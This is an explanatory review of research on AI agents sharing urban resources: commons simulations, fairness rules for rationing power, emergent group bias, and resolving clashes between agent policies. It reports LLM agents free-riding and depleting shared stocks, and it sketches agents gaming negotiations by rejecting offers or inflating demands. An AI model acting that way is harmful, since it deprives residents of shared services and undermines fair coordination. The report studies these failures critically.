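This is the most direct evidence that a shared norm can protect a shared resource. Imitation alone helped little and seems to have reduced the benefit of voting, perhaps because the villager with the most savings has often been overfishing. But the benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o villages lasted only 16.7 rounds, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B villages averaged 32.3.

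The content of the norms mattered too, and it helped to change a harmful norm in time. Gupta and colleagues give examples from the rich lake, where both DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-4o's villagers began by agreeing that everyone should fish at full effort. DeepSeek-R1's villagers had cut the target to 0.6 by round 10, but GPT-4o's took until round 30. By round 50, DeepSeek-R1's policy included penalties, as well as extra support for two villagers at risk of starving.

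### Do better reasoners hoard less?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often cooperated less than other models. The agents played a *public goods game*, in which they pay into a common pot instead of drawing on a common stock. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round, and the software multiplied their contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven shared one pot, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed, so it would earn most by giving nothing and taking a share of what the others gave, which economists call free-riding. Agents could also choose to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another.

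| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |

People in the experiment that inspired this one gave 18.3 tokens on average. The gap between the two kinds of model is large, but it doesn't establish that reasoning itself causes free-riding. o3-mini contributed more as it reasoned more, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each of o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini. Their prompts also gave the agents no goal, so some of the gap may come from how each model understood the point of the game. And the model that lasted longest on Gupta and colleagues'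 rich lake, DeepSeek-R1, is a reasoning model.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) tested newer models on a problem closer to a city's. It simulated four households that generate electricity by day and share an energy reserve at night. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) ran the households for 24 rounds. Each agent had to keep its own household supplied. It could see how full the reserve was but could not communicate with the others, and it had no instruction to protect the reserve.

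Together the households needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from the reserve each round. When the reserve could refill by at least that much, all three models kept it healthy. When it could refill by at most 9.17 kWh, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. The households then had to buy power from the grid, and at least 93% of those purchases came in the second half of the run. By rough arithmetic, the households could have avoided this if each had given up about half a kWh of the 10 it used each night.

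Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested households would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. The models behaved as if they were impatient, though the experiment can't show whether they planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to coordinate. With more reasoning, Gemini's average shortfall, measured against the level at which the reserve refills fastest, dropped from 46% to 10%, but GPT and Grok showed no significant change. The agents had no shared norm, so the experiment didn't test whether a group cap of 9 kWh would have been enough.

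Cooperation is also harder to sustain in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three current small models write strategies for sharing a resource, under instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users who were earning more. When the agents played in groups of four, 56% of users ended up with public-spirited agents, and the groups achieved 91% of the possible welfare. In groups of 64, those figures fell to 19% and 15%. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then do well enough for others to copy them. The problem is therefore more likely to arise among thousands of building controllers on one power network than among the river district's four agents.

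Public-spirited strategies didn't always help in large groups either. When all 64 agents used Gemini's, they achieved only about half of the possible welfare. The agents were anonymous and couldn't negotiate, so they had no way to agree on a limit.

### From a lake to a power line

A fish stock grows from the fish that remain, so overfishing today reduces next year's catch. Few of a city's shared resources regrow from what is left.

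| Resource | How it refills | What overuse does |
|---|---|---|
| Fish in a lake | From the remaining stock | Can destroy the stock for good |
| Battery storage | At the speed of the charger | Leaves it empty until it recharges |
| Capacity on a power line | Immediately, when others stop drawing | Causes a voltage sag or a trip |
| Room in storm drains | As fast as pumps and outlets empty them | Floods streets |
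| Road space | As vehicles leave | Causes queues, and beyond some density fewer vehicles get through |

The simulated energy reserve belongs in the first row despite its name, because it refills like a fish population, fastest when half full and not at all when empty. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that this limits how far their results apply to real batteries. A real battery that four agents drain tonight can be full again tomorrow, so a mistake does less harm and the agents get another chance to learn.

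Agents cannot save a power line's unused capacity for the next hour. A fishing norm can safely err on the side of taking too little, but an overcautious cap on the line just leaves vans uncharged. The rule about releasing unused claims is therefore at least as important as the cap. In storm drains, the scarce resource is empty space, which an agent can hoard by sending water into the drains before the rain arrives.

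City agents may also have less time to debate limits. GovSim's agents talked every month, and the villagers could revise their policy after every harvest, but the feeder may trip within seconds. City agents would have to agree on most of the norm beforehand, including how it should change when supplies run low, and would have less room for the trial and error that saved DeepSeek-R1's villages.

The agents in these experiments are also more alike than a city's would be. *Draining the Energy Commons* gives all four households the same demand, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that every agent in GovSim has the same role and the same right to take from the resource. When agents are this similar, equal shares are an obvious rule to agree on. A water authority and a relief office have different needs, and either might believe its own work is more urgent.

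Finally, the pooled battery relied on emergencies mostly coming at different times. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of an emergency on any night. If the emergencies are independent, three or more happen together on about 0.4% of nights, and the 40 MWh is enough on all other nights. But one storm can flood the pumping stations, fill the shelters and black out the traffic lights in the same hour. All four agents could then truthfully claim 12 MWh each, and the site would be 8 MWh short even though every agent had obeyed the norm.

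## Can a shared norm of fairness tell agents whom to serve first?

When the shared battery runs short even though nobody has hoarded, a norm against hoarding doesn't determine who should go without. Adding a norm of fairness doesn't settle this either, because several rules for dividing a shortage can reasonably be called fair, and they give the same hospital or housing estate very different amounts of power.

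### Four ways to divide a shortage

Suppose the grid agent has 60 MWh to hand out for the night. The hospital claims 20, district A claims 50 and district B claims 30, which makes 100 in total.

| Rule | Hospital | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Hospital first, then proportional | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Strict ranking: hospital, A, B | 20 | 40 | 0 |

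Proportional shares treat all claims alike, so everyone gets 40% less than they claimed. The best defence of this rule is that nobody has to judge whether one person's use of power matters more than another's. But the rule rewards exaggeration. If district A claimed 100 instead of 50, its share would rise to 40 and the hospital's would fall to 8.

Under equal shares, every claimant gets the same amount, whatever it asks for. District A gets 20 whether it claims 50 or 100, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. But someone has to decide who counts as one claimant. If A split into two districts claiming 25 each, all four claimants would get 15, so the two halves of A would have 30 between them and the hospital would lose 5. Equal shares for districts can also give households different amounts. If A has 5,000 households and B has 3,000, each household in A gets 4 kWh and each in B gets almost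 7.

Putting the hospital first is a judgement about need. A power cut in an operating theatre can kill someone, while most households can get through an evening without power. Someone still has to decide how much of the hospital's 20 MWh goes to running the theatres and how much to lighting the car park.

Strict ranking serves the most important claim in full, then the next, until the power runs out. It makes most sense when a partial share is useless. If district A needs 40 MWh to run a pumping station that can't operate on less, giving it 25 would waste the power, and the streets would still flood. When a partial share would still help, the rule leaves district B without power so that A can have most of what it asked for.

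More technical definitions of fairness don't settle the matter either. *Distributive Justice* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024), a set of lecture slides from Imperial College London, lists several, including an *egalitarian* allocation, which makes the worst-off agent as satisfied as possible. This gives the proportional split if satisfaction means the fraction of a claim that is met, and the equal split if it means the amount of power received. The slides also call an allocation "proportional" when all agents receive the same share, which is the equal split in the table. Two agents from different makers could therefore both follow a norm to "share proportionally" and divide the same 60 MWh differently.

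Pitt, Busquets and Riveret (2013), in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems*, cite Aristotle's maxim that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally, in proportion to their relevant similarities and differences. The maxim doesn't specify which differences are relevant, so it could be used to defend any row in the table.

### Can language models work out who comes first?

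In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find a fair order by themselves for allocating limited places in housing programmes for homeless people in St. Louis. They gave the models households' answers from official assessments, asked them to compare households two at a time, and combined the results into a ranking. The rankings differed between runs of the same model, between models, and from the official scores. They were also worse at predicting caseworkers' actual decisions than the official scores, which weren't very good predictors themselves.

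People disagree about the aim, which is part of the difficulty. Homelessness services in the United States put the most vulnerable first, while medical triage often favours whoever would benefit most. In an earlier experiment that Pokharel and colleagues repeated with language models, 458 people recruited online chose which of two households should get the more intensive help. Their choices fell into two styles, favouring either the household at greater risk of becoming homeless again or the one at lower risk. An agent that tried to copy human judgement would still have to choose between these styles.

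*Can LLMs Rank?*, a follow-up by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), separates two kinds of inconsistency. In one, a model may put the first household ahead of the second, the second ahead of the third, and the third ahead of the first. No ranking can respect all three answers, so a household's place depends on how the software happens to break the circle. The study's consistency score is 1 when there are no such circles and 0 when there are as many as possible. Deciding every comparison by coin flip would create a circle in about a quarter of all groups of three, and would score close to 0 on a long list.

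The other kind is a ranking that changes from one run to the next. A judge could put the households in a random order and follow it in every comparison without contradicting itself, then produce an unrelated order the next day. Across data on homelessness and emergency-room patients, the Llama model had the fewest circles and the Qwen model gave the most stable rankings, so a model chosen on one measure alone could do poorly on the other. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure can detect a judge that is biased in the same way every time.

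Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap in more abstract problems. The models divided goods in ways that didn't match people's preferences, and they failed to use money to make up for an unequal division.

These results suggest that a norm for rationing should state a specific rule, including who counts as a claimant and what counts as need, instead of telling agents to be fair. But a written rule can still be a bad one. More than a thousand North American communities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to rank homeless people by vulnerability, but it fell out of favour after critics found that it was racially biased and predicted outcomes poorly.

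### When the same district keeps losing

A single dark night in district B might be tolerable. If the shortage lasts all week, strict ranking makes every night the same.

A guaranteed minimum prevents the worst of this. Suppose each district is entitled to 10 MWh, enough for refrigerators, phones and stairwell lights, before the ranking applies. The hospital then gets 20 MWh, district A gets 30 and district B gets 10. But if the supply fell to 35 MWh, it could not cover both the hospital's claim and the two minimums, which total 40 MWh, and the norm would have to specify which to reduce.

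Another remedy is to let priority rise with waiting time, as computer operating systems do to keep minor tasks from waiting forever. Suppose district A starts with three points and B with one. A district gains a point each night it comes second and returns to its starting score after a night in first place. If ties go to the district that has waited longer, B comes first every third night. On those nights it gets its full 30 MWh of the 40 left after the hospital's share.

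A points system of this kind records only how long a district has waited. A ledger of past sacrifices also records how much the district has lost. Suppose that after two nights of strict ranking, the city serves first whichever district has received the smaller fraction of its claims so far.

| Night | A receives | B receives | A's claims met so far | B's claims met so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
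| 1 | 40 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 50% | 50% |

The points system would have put district A first again on the fourth night, because B's points would have gone back to one. The ledger keeps B first until the two districts are level.

But a ledger depends on accurate claims. A district that always asked for twice what it needed would look badly neglected and collect credit for it. Extra power on the third night also cannot restore medicine that spoiled on the first. A ledger therefore suits losses that can be made up later, with a floor to protect against permanent ones.

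### Letting agents vote on what counts

A city could let the agents weigh several principles rather than choose one for them in advance. Pitt and colleagues took this idea from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who identified seven principles that people have used to divide goods: equality, need, ability, effort, productivity, social utility, and supply and demand. Rescher argued that none is adequate alone, and that a fair division has to accommodate every claim that is legitimate in the situation.

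Pitt and colleagues turned this into a procedure and tested it in a simulation. Each agent produces some of a resource but needs more than it can produce, so the agents pool what they have. They can cheat by holding some back or taking more than their allotment. Every round, the software ranks the agents under each principle, using records such as how much an agent has contributed and how well the group has met its past requests. It gives points for each place in each ranking, multiplies them by the weight of that principle, and adds them up. It then serves the agent with the most points first, then the next, until nothing is left.

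The agents set the weights themselves by voting on the principles after each round. Each agent prefers the principles that ranked it highest. A principle that does better than average in the vote gains weight for the next round, and one that does worse loses weight.

In the simulations, this was the only method tested that kept the group together and benefited the agents that followed the rules. It also produced a fairer result than rationing or fixed weights. Pitt and colleagues measured fairness with the Gini index, which is 0 here when every agent receives the same fraction of what it asked for. Single rounds were often rather unfair, but allocations over a whole run were very fair. The ranking by past treatment probably helped, because it moves agents up after they miss out, much as the ledger does for district B.

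The method could still be dangerous for a hospital. Pitt and Mertzani work through one round with three unnamed agents and three equally weighted principles. Their numbers fit the river district if we give the agents invented roles. The principle of need favours whoever has made the smallest requests, as in the simulation, presumably to discourage exaggeration. Contribution favours district A, which has the most solar panels, and past treatment favours district B.

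| Claimant | Need | Contribution | Past treatment | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| District A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| District B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

District B takes its 30 MWh, district A takes the other 30, and the hospital gets nothing. The two districts then outvote the hospital, so need counts for less. It scores 5.5, compared with 6 for contribution and 6.5 for past treatment.

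In a long simulation this would tend to correct itself, because the hospital would then have the strongest complaint about past treatment, but a patient on a ventilator cannot wait that long. The hospital's essential supply therefore has to be kept out of the vote, and the agents could then vote on how to divide the rest.

Pitt and Diaconescu warn in *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources* that constant change can distress the people behind the agents, even if everyone is treated fairly in the long run, and that some people may prefer a stable arrangement that is slightly unfair to them. The simulations also assume that supplies are short at any given moment but sufficient over time. If the river district is short of power every night, there is no later surplus from which to repay anyone. The tenants of district B also have no vote of their own in this procedure, which matters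 for who may choose the rule.

### How agents could come to share an unfair norm

Agents can also agree on an unfair norm and follow it faithfully. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS in Berlin, describes a hypothetical scenario in which this might happen in a welfare system. The researchers know of no welfare system that uses interacting agents in this way yet. They extrapolate from the failures of simpler automated systems, above all SyRI, which the Dutch government used to look for welfare fraud.

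In the scenario, public authorities use agents to check applications, pay benefits and investigate fraud, and citizens have agents that apply on their behalf. An unplanned social score then develops in six steps:

1. An authority's agent estimates the risk that an applicant is committing fraud. The law forbids it to use ethnicity or religion, but it can use postcode or educational history, which may be closely correlated with them. Such stand-ins are called *proxies*.
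2. The authority passes the result to other agencies. Their agents receive the label "high risk" without the data or the uncertainty behind it, and treat it as a fact about the person, like an age or an address.
3. Those agents rely on similar data and methods, so they tend to reach the same conclusion. Each counts the others' agreement as confirmation.
4. The agencies investigate "high-risk" people more often and therefore find more irregularities. Refusing them support also saves money, which the system records as a success.
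5. Some people stop applying in order to avoid scrutiny. The agents interpret fewer applications as less need, and the authorities reduce the budget.
6. People lose trust in the authorities. Their agents start withholding information or stop dealing with the system, and the authorities' agents may take this as a further sign of risk.

Nobody decided to give citizens a social score, yet one label now affects how every agency treats a person.

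The agreement in the third step is much weaker evidence than it appears. If five agents each mislabelled 10% of people independently, all five would be wrong about the same person once in 100,000 cases, but if four of them copy the first, that rises to one case in ten. The agreement becomes something like a social norm when agents are penalised for breaking it. Darius and colleagues suggest that audits would reward decisions consistent with earlier ones, so an agent that gave a "high-risk" applicant the benefit of the doubt would look faulty.

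The early steps have the best support from real cases. The Dutch authorities used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. It drew on data such as place of residence and household size. The authorities could share its risk reports with other agencies, and they did not tell the people concerned about the reports. In Australia, a Royal Commission called the automated debt-recovery scheme Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". But neither system used agents that learned norms from one another. A shared database could spread a false label as well as such agents could, so these cases are better evidence about the danger of sharing labels than about norms that emerge among agents.

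Welfare also differs from most of what cities automate. Dedyaev finds that American cities mainly use AI to streamline services, while state governments more often combine support with decisions about who may receive it. Agents that run traffic signals, power and relief would probably harm people by delaying service rather than denying it.

The same kind of copying could still occur in the river district, where the grid agent might rank the housing estate low because it files few outage reports. If the relief agent used that ranking to route its vans, the estate would get fewer visits, and the county would have fewer records of people there who needed help. The next low ranking would seem better supported than the last. The city would need information that doesn't depend on the agents' labels to notice this. Electricity meters, for example, can show which homes have no power even if nobody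 has reported it.

### Bias that no single agent shows

In the welfare scenario, the problem starts with one agent's biased judgement. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) found that a group of agents can also develop a bias even when tests of each agent alone reveal none.

In one experiment, groups of 24 copies of a language model played a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions but didn't know that it belonged to a larger group. The groups still settled on a single letter, which took about 15 rounds with three of the four models tested.

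When the only options were Q and M, more groups settled on one letter than on the other. Neither letter had any advantage, and agents with no memory of earlier games chose each about half the time, so chance alone should have split the groups about evenly.

The results for Llama 3.1 show where the bias came from. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and were still balanced in their second. By the third, they chose M about 56% of the time. Agents usually kept a letter that had worked and switched after a failure, but they favored M after failing with both letters. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed in the opposite order went back to Q only 45% of the time. Each game then gave other agents more successes with M, until the whole group used it.

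Testing one agent with an empty memory could not reveal this difference, because it appears only after certain sequences of success and failure. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test groups of agents as well as individual ones.

Critics have objected that such behaviour may be indistinguishable from data leakage, in which a model reproduces what it learned about an experiment from its training text. The researchers' *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that more work is needed. The objection seems to weaken the finding that agents form conventions more than the finding about bias. A model that had read about naming games might know that groups usually agree on a name, but this would not explain why it returned to M more readily than to Q.

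These results about letters may not carry over to decisions about people. The models are now old, every group consisted of copies of one model, and the researchers list conventions about gender and race as a subject for future work. Still, agents that have to agree on an order of service face a similar choice whenever two orders would work equally well. If districts A and B had identical claims, either order would prevent a clash, but the agents' choice would matter a great deal to the residents. Before a storm, a city could check for a bias toward one name by running the same shortage many times with all four agents together, swapping the districts' names in half of the runs, and counting how often each name comes first.

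## Do shared norms prevent clashes between policies?

A shared norm could prevent a clash between two agents' policies, but only if it covers the case and both agents can tell that it applies. For example, an agreed order of service determines which district the grid agent powers first, but not whether the pumping agent should open a gate and release water onto a road that the traffic agent has just filled with cars.

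### Three kinds of clash

| Kind of clash | Example by the river | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Two commands to one device | The traffic agent wants a green light for cars on the river road, and the relief agent wants one for vans on the side street | Compare the commands |
| Opposed effects on one place | The traffic agent sends cars down the river road while the pumping agent floods it | Forecast what the commands will do together |
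| Incompatible mandates | The road must stay open until everyone has left, and the hospital basement must stay dry, but there isn't time for both | Compare the duties with the time available |

Contradictory commands to one device are the easiest clashes to catch. *Death by AI* (Falco, 2020) describes parking software that offers the same free space to two vehicles. Falco considers conflicting commands inevitable in a city with thousands of automated systems, and proposes a dedicated network that would detect the double booking and turn one vehicle away. Falco leaves the costs and benefits of this design open.

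Opposed effects are harder to spot because no single device receives contradictory orders. *CityResolver* (Ma, Stankovic and Feng, 2018) gives an example from lower Manhattan. A traffic service requests green lights along First Avenue while an emergency service requests them along East 4th Street. The requests contradict each other at one junction, which is easy to see. But together they may also push traffic into the nearby East Village and breach its noise and carbon monoxide limits, although neither service gave any command about that area.

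A change in the weather can turn a clash of effects into a clash of mandates. Suppose 600 cars still have to leave by the river road. At 15 cars a minute, that takes 40 minutes. If the water will reach the hospital basement in an hour, the pumping agent can wait for the last car to leave and then open the gate. If the water will arrive in 25 minutes, 225 cars will still be in the district when it does, and no timetable can satisfy both mandates.

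### Why agents with the same values still clash

Even if all four agents accept the norm that saving lives comes before protecting property, they may see different data. The pumping agent reads water levels but can't see the road, and the traffic agent counts cars but can't see the hospital basement, where the backup generators are. Each concludes that its own plan saves lives. Billhardt, Fernández and colleagues (2018), in *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities*, note that even agents built by one designer to cooperate have partial and perhaps inconsistent views of the whole. Han and colleagues call coordination a central technical challenge for urban agents because each has a partial view and a local objective.

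Sharing all the data would remove this cause of clashes but not the others. The water authority has a duty to keep the hospital dry, and neither it nor the transport department has authorised its agent to weigh patients against drivers. The two agents can therefore rank the possible outcomes identically and still not be allowed to act on that ranking.

The norm may also fail to cover the case. "Lives before property" gives no way to compare a small risk to several hundred drivers with a large risk to a few patients. Even a numerical norm can fail to settle a choice. Ma and colleagues consider a rule that noise near a school must stay below 50 decibels. One plan puts the noise between 50 and 100 decibels for 12 minutes, while another puts it above 100 for two minutes. Agents committed to the same limit could each defend a different plan, because the first has a lower peak and the second a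 shorter breach.

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *DeResolver*, think that well-designed city services don't often clash. When they do, it is usually because the city has added a service or requirement, its environment has changed, or something unexpected has happened. The people who write a norm are least likely to have foreseen these situations. A written norm should therefore work best against recurring clashes, such as vans and cars meeting at the same junction every evening.

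### Ten services in a simulated New York

A series of simulations of New York, published between 2018 and 2021, is the fullest early test of a common set of requirements. Ten services operated on the same streets, managing traffic, emergency vehicles, accidents, road repairs, pedestrians, carbon monoxide, fine particles, parking, noise and public events. The studies predate language-model agents, and each service had one fixed job.

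The system worked in five steps:

1. Each service sends the commands it wants to a city operations centre instead of straight to the equipment.
2. A simulator forecasts how the city would change if all the commands went ahead.
3. A monitor checks the forecast against the city's requirements, and the centre approves the commands if the forecast meets them all.
4. If the forecast shows a breach, software draws up a few alternatives that reject, delay or replace some of the commands, and the simulator forecasts the result of each.
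5. The centre picks an alternative without a breach if there is one. Otherwise it shows a city manager the trade-offs.

To draw up the alternatives, the software weights each command by its current priority, then searches for the set with the highest total weight. It never accepts two contradictory commands, and it accepts or rejects dependent commands together. In the Manhattan example, the traffic service requests seven green lights with a weight of 1 each, the emergency service requests three with a weight of 2 each, and the requests conflict at one junction. The best set includes all three emergency requests and the other six traffic requests, for a total weight of 12. Rejecting all the traffic requests would have given a total of 6.

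Ma, Bartocci and colleagues (2019), in *SaSTL*, improved the language in which the city states its requirements. The earlier version used signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how a measurement may change over time. It could set a noise limit for one sensor but not for the average across an area. The new logic adds averages over an area and counts of places. A rule about schools then looks roughly like this:

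For every school: □[0,30] (average noise within 1 km < 50 dB)

The box means "at every moment in the next 30 minutes". Under another rule, at least one hospital within 5 km must have no congestion around it for an hour after an accident. Ma and colleagues collected 1,000 real requirements from city codes and standards. They found that the older logic could express 18.4% of them in a single formula, while the new one could express 95%. The remaining 5% depended on complicated or ambiguous formulas, or on other rules.

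They then simulated 30 days in three versions of the city.

| Average result | No monitor | Older logic | New logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicles' wait (seconds) | 20.32 | 12.93 | 11.88 |
| Other vehicles' wait (seconds) | 112.12 | 70.98 | 59.22 |
| Pedestrians' wait (seconds) | 190.2 | 130.9 | 61.1 |
| Noise (dB) | 73.32 | 49.27 | 41.42 |
| Air quality index (lower is better) | 67.91 | 51.22 | 40.18 |

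The new system improved air quality by 40.8% and cut emergency vehicles' waiting time by about 42% compared with having no monitor. Ma and colleagues also report a 47.2% improvement in pedestrian waiting time, but that percentage matches their figures for vehicles, and their figures for pedestrians show a drop of 68%.

The version without a monitor is a weak baseline, since few cities would let ten services send contradictory commands to the same traffic lights. The older logic is a fairer comparison. The new logic more than halved pedestrians' waiting time relative to the older one, but saved emergency vehicles only about one second. It also cut breaches of the requirements over the 30 days from 219 to 173. Five services, including the two meant to clean the air, caused 71.3% of the breaches.

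The services in this study asked a centre for permission instead of adopting norms themselves. The centre held the requirements, forecast the consequences of each request and could refuse it. The results therefore support combining common standards, prediction and authority, but they can't show how much the standards would achieve alone. Prediction was also easier than it would be in a real city. In the 2018 version, both the forecasts and the city itself ran on SUMO, a traffic simulator, so the model used for forecasting closely matched the city it was predicting.

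Speed is another limit. Checking five requirements took about 101 seconds on eight processor threads, down from nearly 45 minutes with the standard method. Faster hardware would shorten the check, but the office building in Ghoroghi's example has only 60 seconds to decide.

Ma, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Spatial-Temporal Specification-Based Monitoring System for Smart Cities*, also ran the monitor on real records from Chicago and from Aarhus in Denmark. Between 11 a.m. and 2 p.m., traffic near public events in Aarhus met the requirements on fewer than half of the days. The monitor can therefore find breaches in real data, but it controlled nothing in either city. Later studies, again in simulations, have mostly looked for ways to settle clashes without a central authority.

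### Settling clashes by a fixed ranking

The simplest way to resolve a clash is to rank the services or norms in advance and give priority to the higher-ranked one. An agent that knows the ranking and the facts can work out the answer without exchanging offers or waiting for anyone.

The 2018 study tested CityGuard, a crude version that accepts only the action with the highest priority. These are the results for a clash between the traffic and emergency services.

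| | No control | Fixed ranking | Choice among forecast options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicles' wait (seconds) | 21.0 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Carbon monoxide (mg) | 53.1 | 67.9 | 39.7 |
| Noise (dB) | 67.7 | 72.4 | 46.5 |
| Requirements breached | 20 | 7 | 0 |

The fixed ranking got ambulances through fastest, but it left the air dirtier and the streets noisier than no control at all. Both methods kept the average wait below the city's ten-second limit for emergency vehicles, so the extra speed wasn't needed to meet it. In a larger clash among five services, the ranking reduced breaches only from 39 to 32, while choosing among forecast options reduced them to 4.

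Some of this failure comes from ranking whole services. CityGuard rejects a lower-ranked service's harmless commands along with the harmful ones. Ranking norms instead would let the traffic agent keep its green lights wherever they don't delay an ambulance. But any fixed ranking will work poorly when priorities depend on the situation. Ma and colleagues point out that clearing congestion may matter more than reducing noise at rush hour and less at other times.

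A ranking can also favour inaction without anyone intending it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes "deny-overrides", a rule borrowed from computer security under which a command fails if any policy forbids it. Under this rule, a policy against flooding an occupied road would keep the river gate shut, and the water would go into the hospital instead. The paper also finds that no existing method for resolving clashes, including voting and asking a language model to decide, offers formal guarantees when the policies are of different types, such as a soft guideline and a hard access rule.

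### Settling clashes by negotiation

Negotiation can work alongside norms. In Billhardt and colleagues' scheme, norms determine which agreements are valid, and the agents negotiate to choose one. For example, a norm might require every green light to last between 10 and 60 seconds, and the agents would negotiate the exact length.

Yuan and colleagues simulated this kind of bargaining at nine traffic lights in Shenzhen, using real vehicle data. A traffic service, a pedestrian service and an environmental service took turns proposing the length of the next light. A proposal took effect if the other two services accepted it. If the services had not agreed by the deadline, the light used a default setting.

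In light traffic, negotiation cut pollution by 33.1% and pedestrians' waiting time by 12.1% compared with always putting the traffic service first, but vehicles waited 6.8% longer. (The paper's abstract swaps the figures for pollution and pedestrians.) In heavy traffic, pollution fell by 39%, but vehicles waited 37% longer. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a city values lower pollution relative to shorter vehicle waits, which the negotiation doesn't determine.

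Bargaining also favors the services that are better at it. Each service learned to predict which proposals the others would accept. When the traffic service used these predictions, its vehicles waited 58.5% less than when it bargained without them against the same opponents. A city department with older software could therefore lose out even if its needs were just as urgent. Yuan and colleagues also assume that all the services are honest, and they keep the default setting secret from the services. If the pumping agent knew that the gate would open when the deadline was missed, it could get the gate opened by rejecting every offer.

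Language models can negotiate over power equipment too. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet opposing goals on a simulated power grid. In the hour tested, one agent's goal was to save money by running diesel generators and discharging two batteries. The other's was to save fuel and charge the batteries in case of an emergency. Poudel and colleagues compared three procedures over 20 trials. In the scores below, 1 is an agent's best possible result and 0 is its worst.

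| Procedure | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| A language model as mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| A fixed formula that proposes compromises | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Splitting the difference at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three procedures did better than splitting the difference, because the agents gave way on what mattered least to them. The cost agent, for example, was fairly willing to give up diesel in exchange for battery power. Poudel and colleagues conclude that direct negotiation was the most efficient but the least fair and predictable. The average gap between the two agents was widest with a mediator, however, so the unfairness of direct negotiation must lie in individual trials.

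In one trial, direct negotiation took five rounds to reach agreement and mediation took nine. The formula produced no agreement in ten rounds because the reserve agent would not switch from charging to discharging. The software then imposed its latest compromise.

The formula gives more weight to an agent that has moved closer to the compromise since its opening proposal. If an agent halves its distance from the current compromise, its weight doubles. This encourages flexibility, but an agent could exploit it by opening with a demand it doesn't need and then appearing to give way.

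Compromise works for batteries because they can charge or discharge by any amount. It may not work for the gate by the river, since opening it halfway could put enough water on the road to stop the cars without lowering the level enough to save the basement. Taking turns doesn't help either if the flood happens only once.

A higher body can also influence a negotiation without taking it over, though it still needs the authority to intervene. Im, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight*, let managers of neighbouring sectors of airspace bargain with one another while a regulator used something like a tax to steer them towards efficient and fair outcomes. In their experiments, the strength of the regulator's intervention affected the balance between efficiency and how quickly the managers agreed.

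### Referring clashes to someone else

A person or higher body can consider things that neither the ranking nor the agents' objectives include. If both agents have the same owner, the owner can decide. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) points out that agents with independent principals have no shared owner to do this, so the principals have to agree on an arbiter or a policy before the dispute arises. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the dispute would go to the most local body able to settle it, which would keep the decision close to the people affected. But the river district's four principals may have no common superior below the state government.

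Qian and colleagues propose a protocol, a set of standard messages, for such cases. Before acting, each agent announces what it intends to do and which resources it will use. Software looks for overlapping plans and reports any clash to those involved, who can accept the report, dispute it or send the matter to the arbiter. The protocol distinguishes several kinds of clash, including overlapping plans, contradictory assumptions and disputes over authority. If the agent controlling the gate by the river announced that it would open at 9.40, the traffic agent could stop sending cars at 9.20, and the two might never need an arbiter.

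If nobody settles a dispute in time, the protocol freezes the disputed resource so that no agent can change it further. This works for the shared computer code that Qian and colleagues used to test the protocol, because edits to a file can wait. But if the resource is a floodgate, the water keeps rising while the gate is frozen, and the freeze favours whichever agent wanted the gate left where it is.

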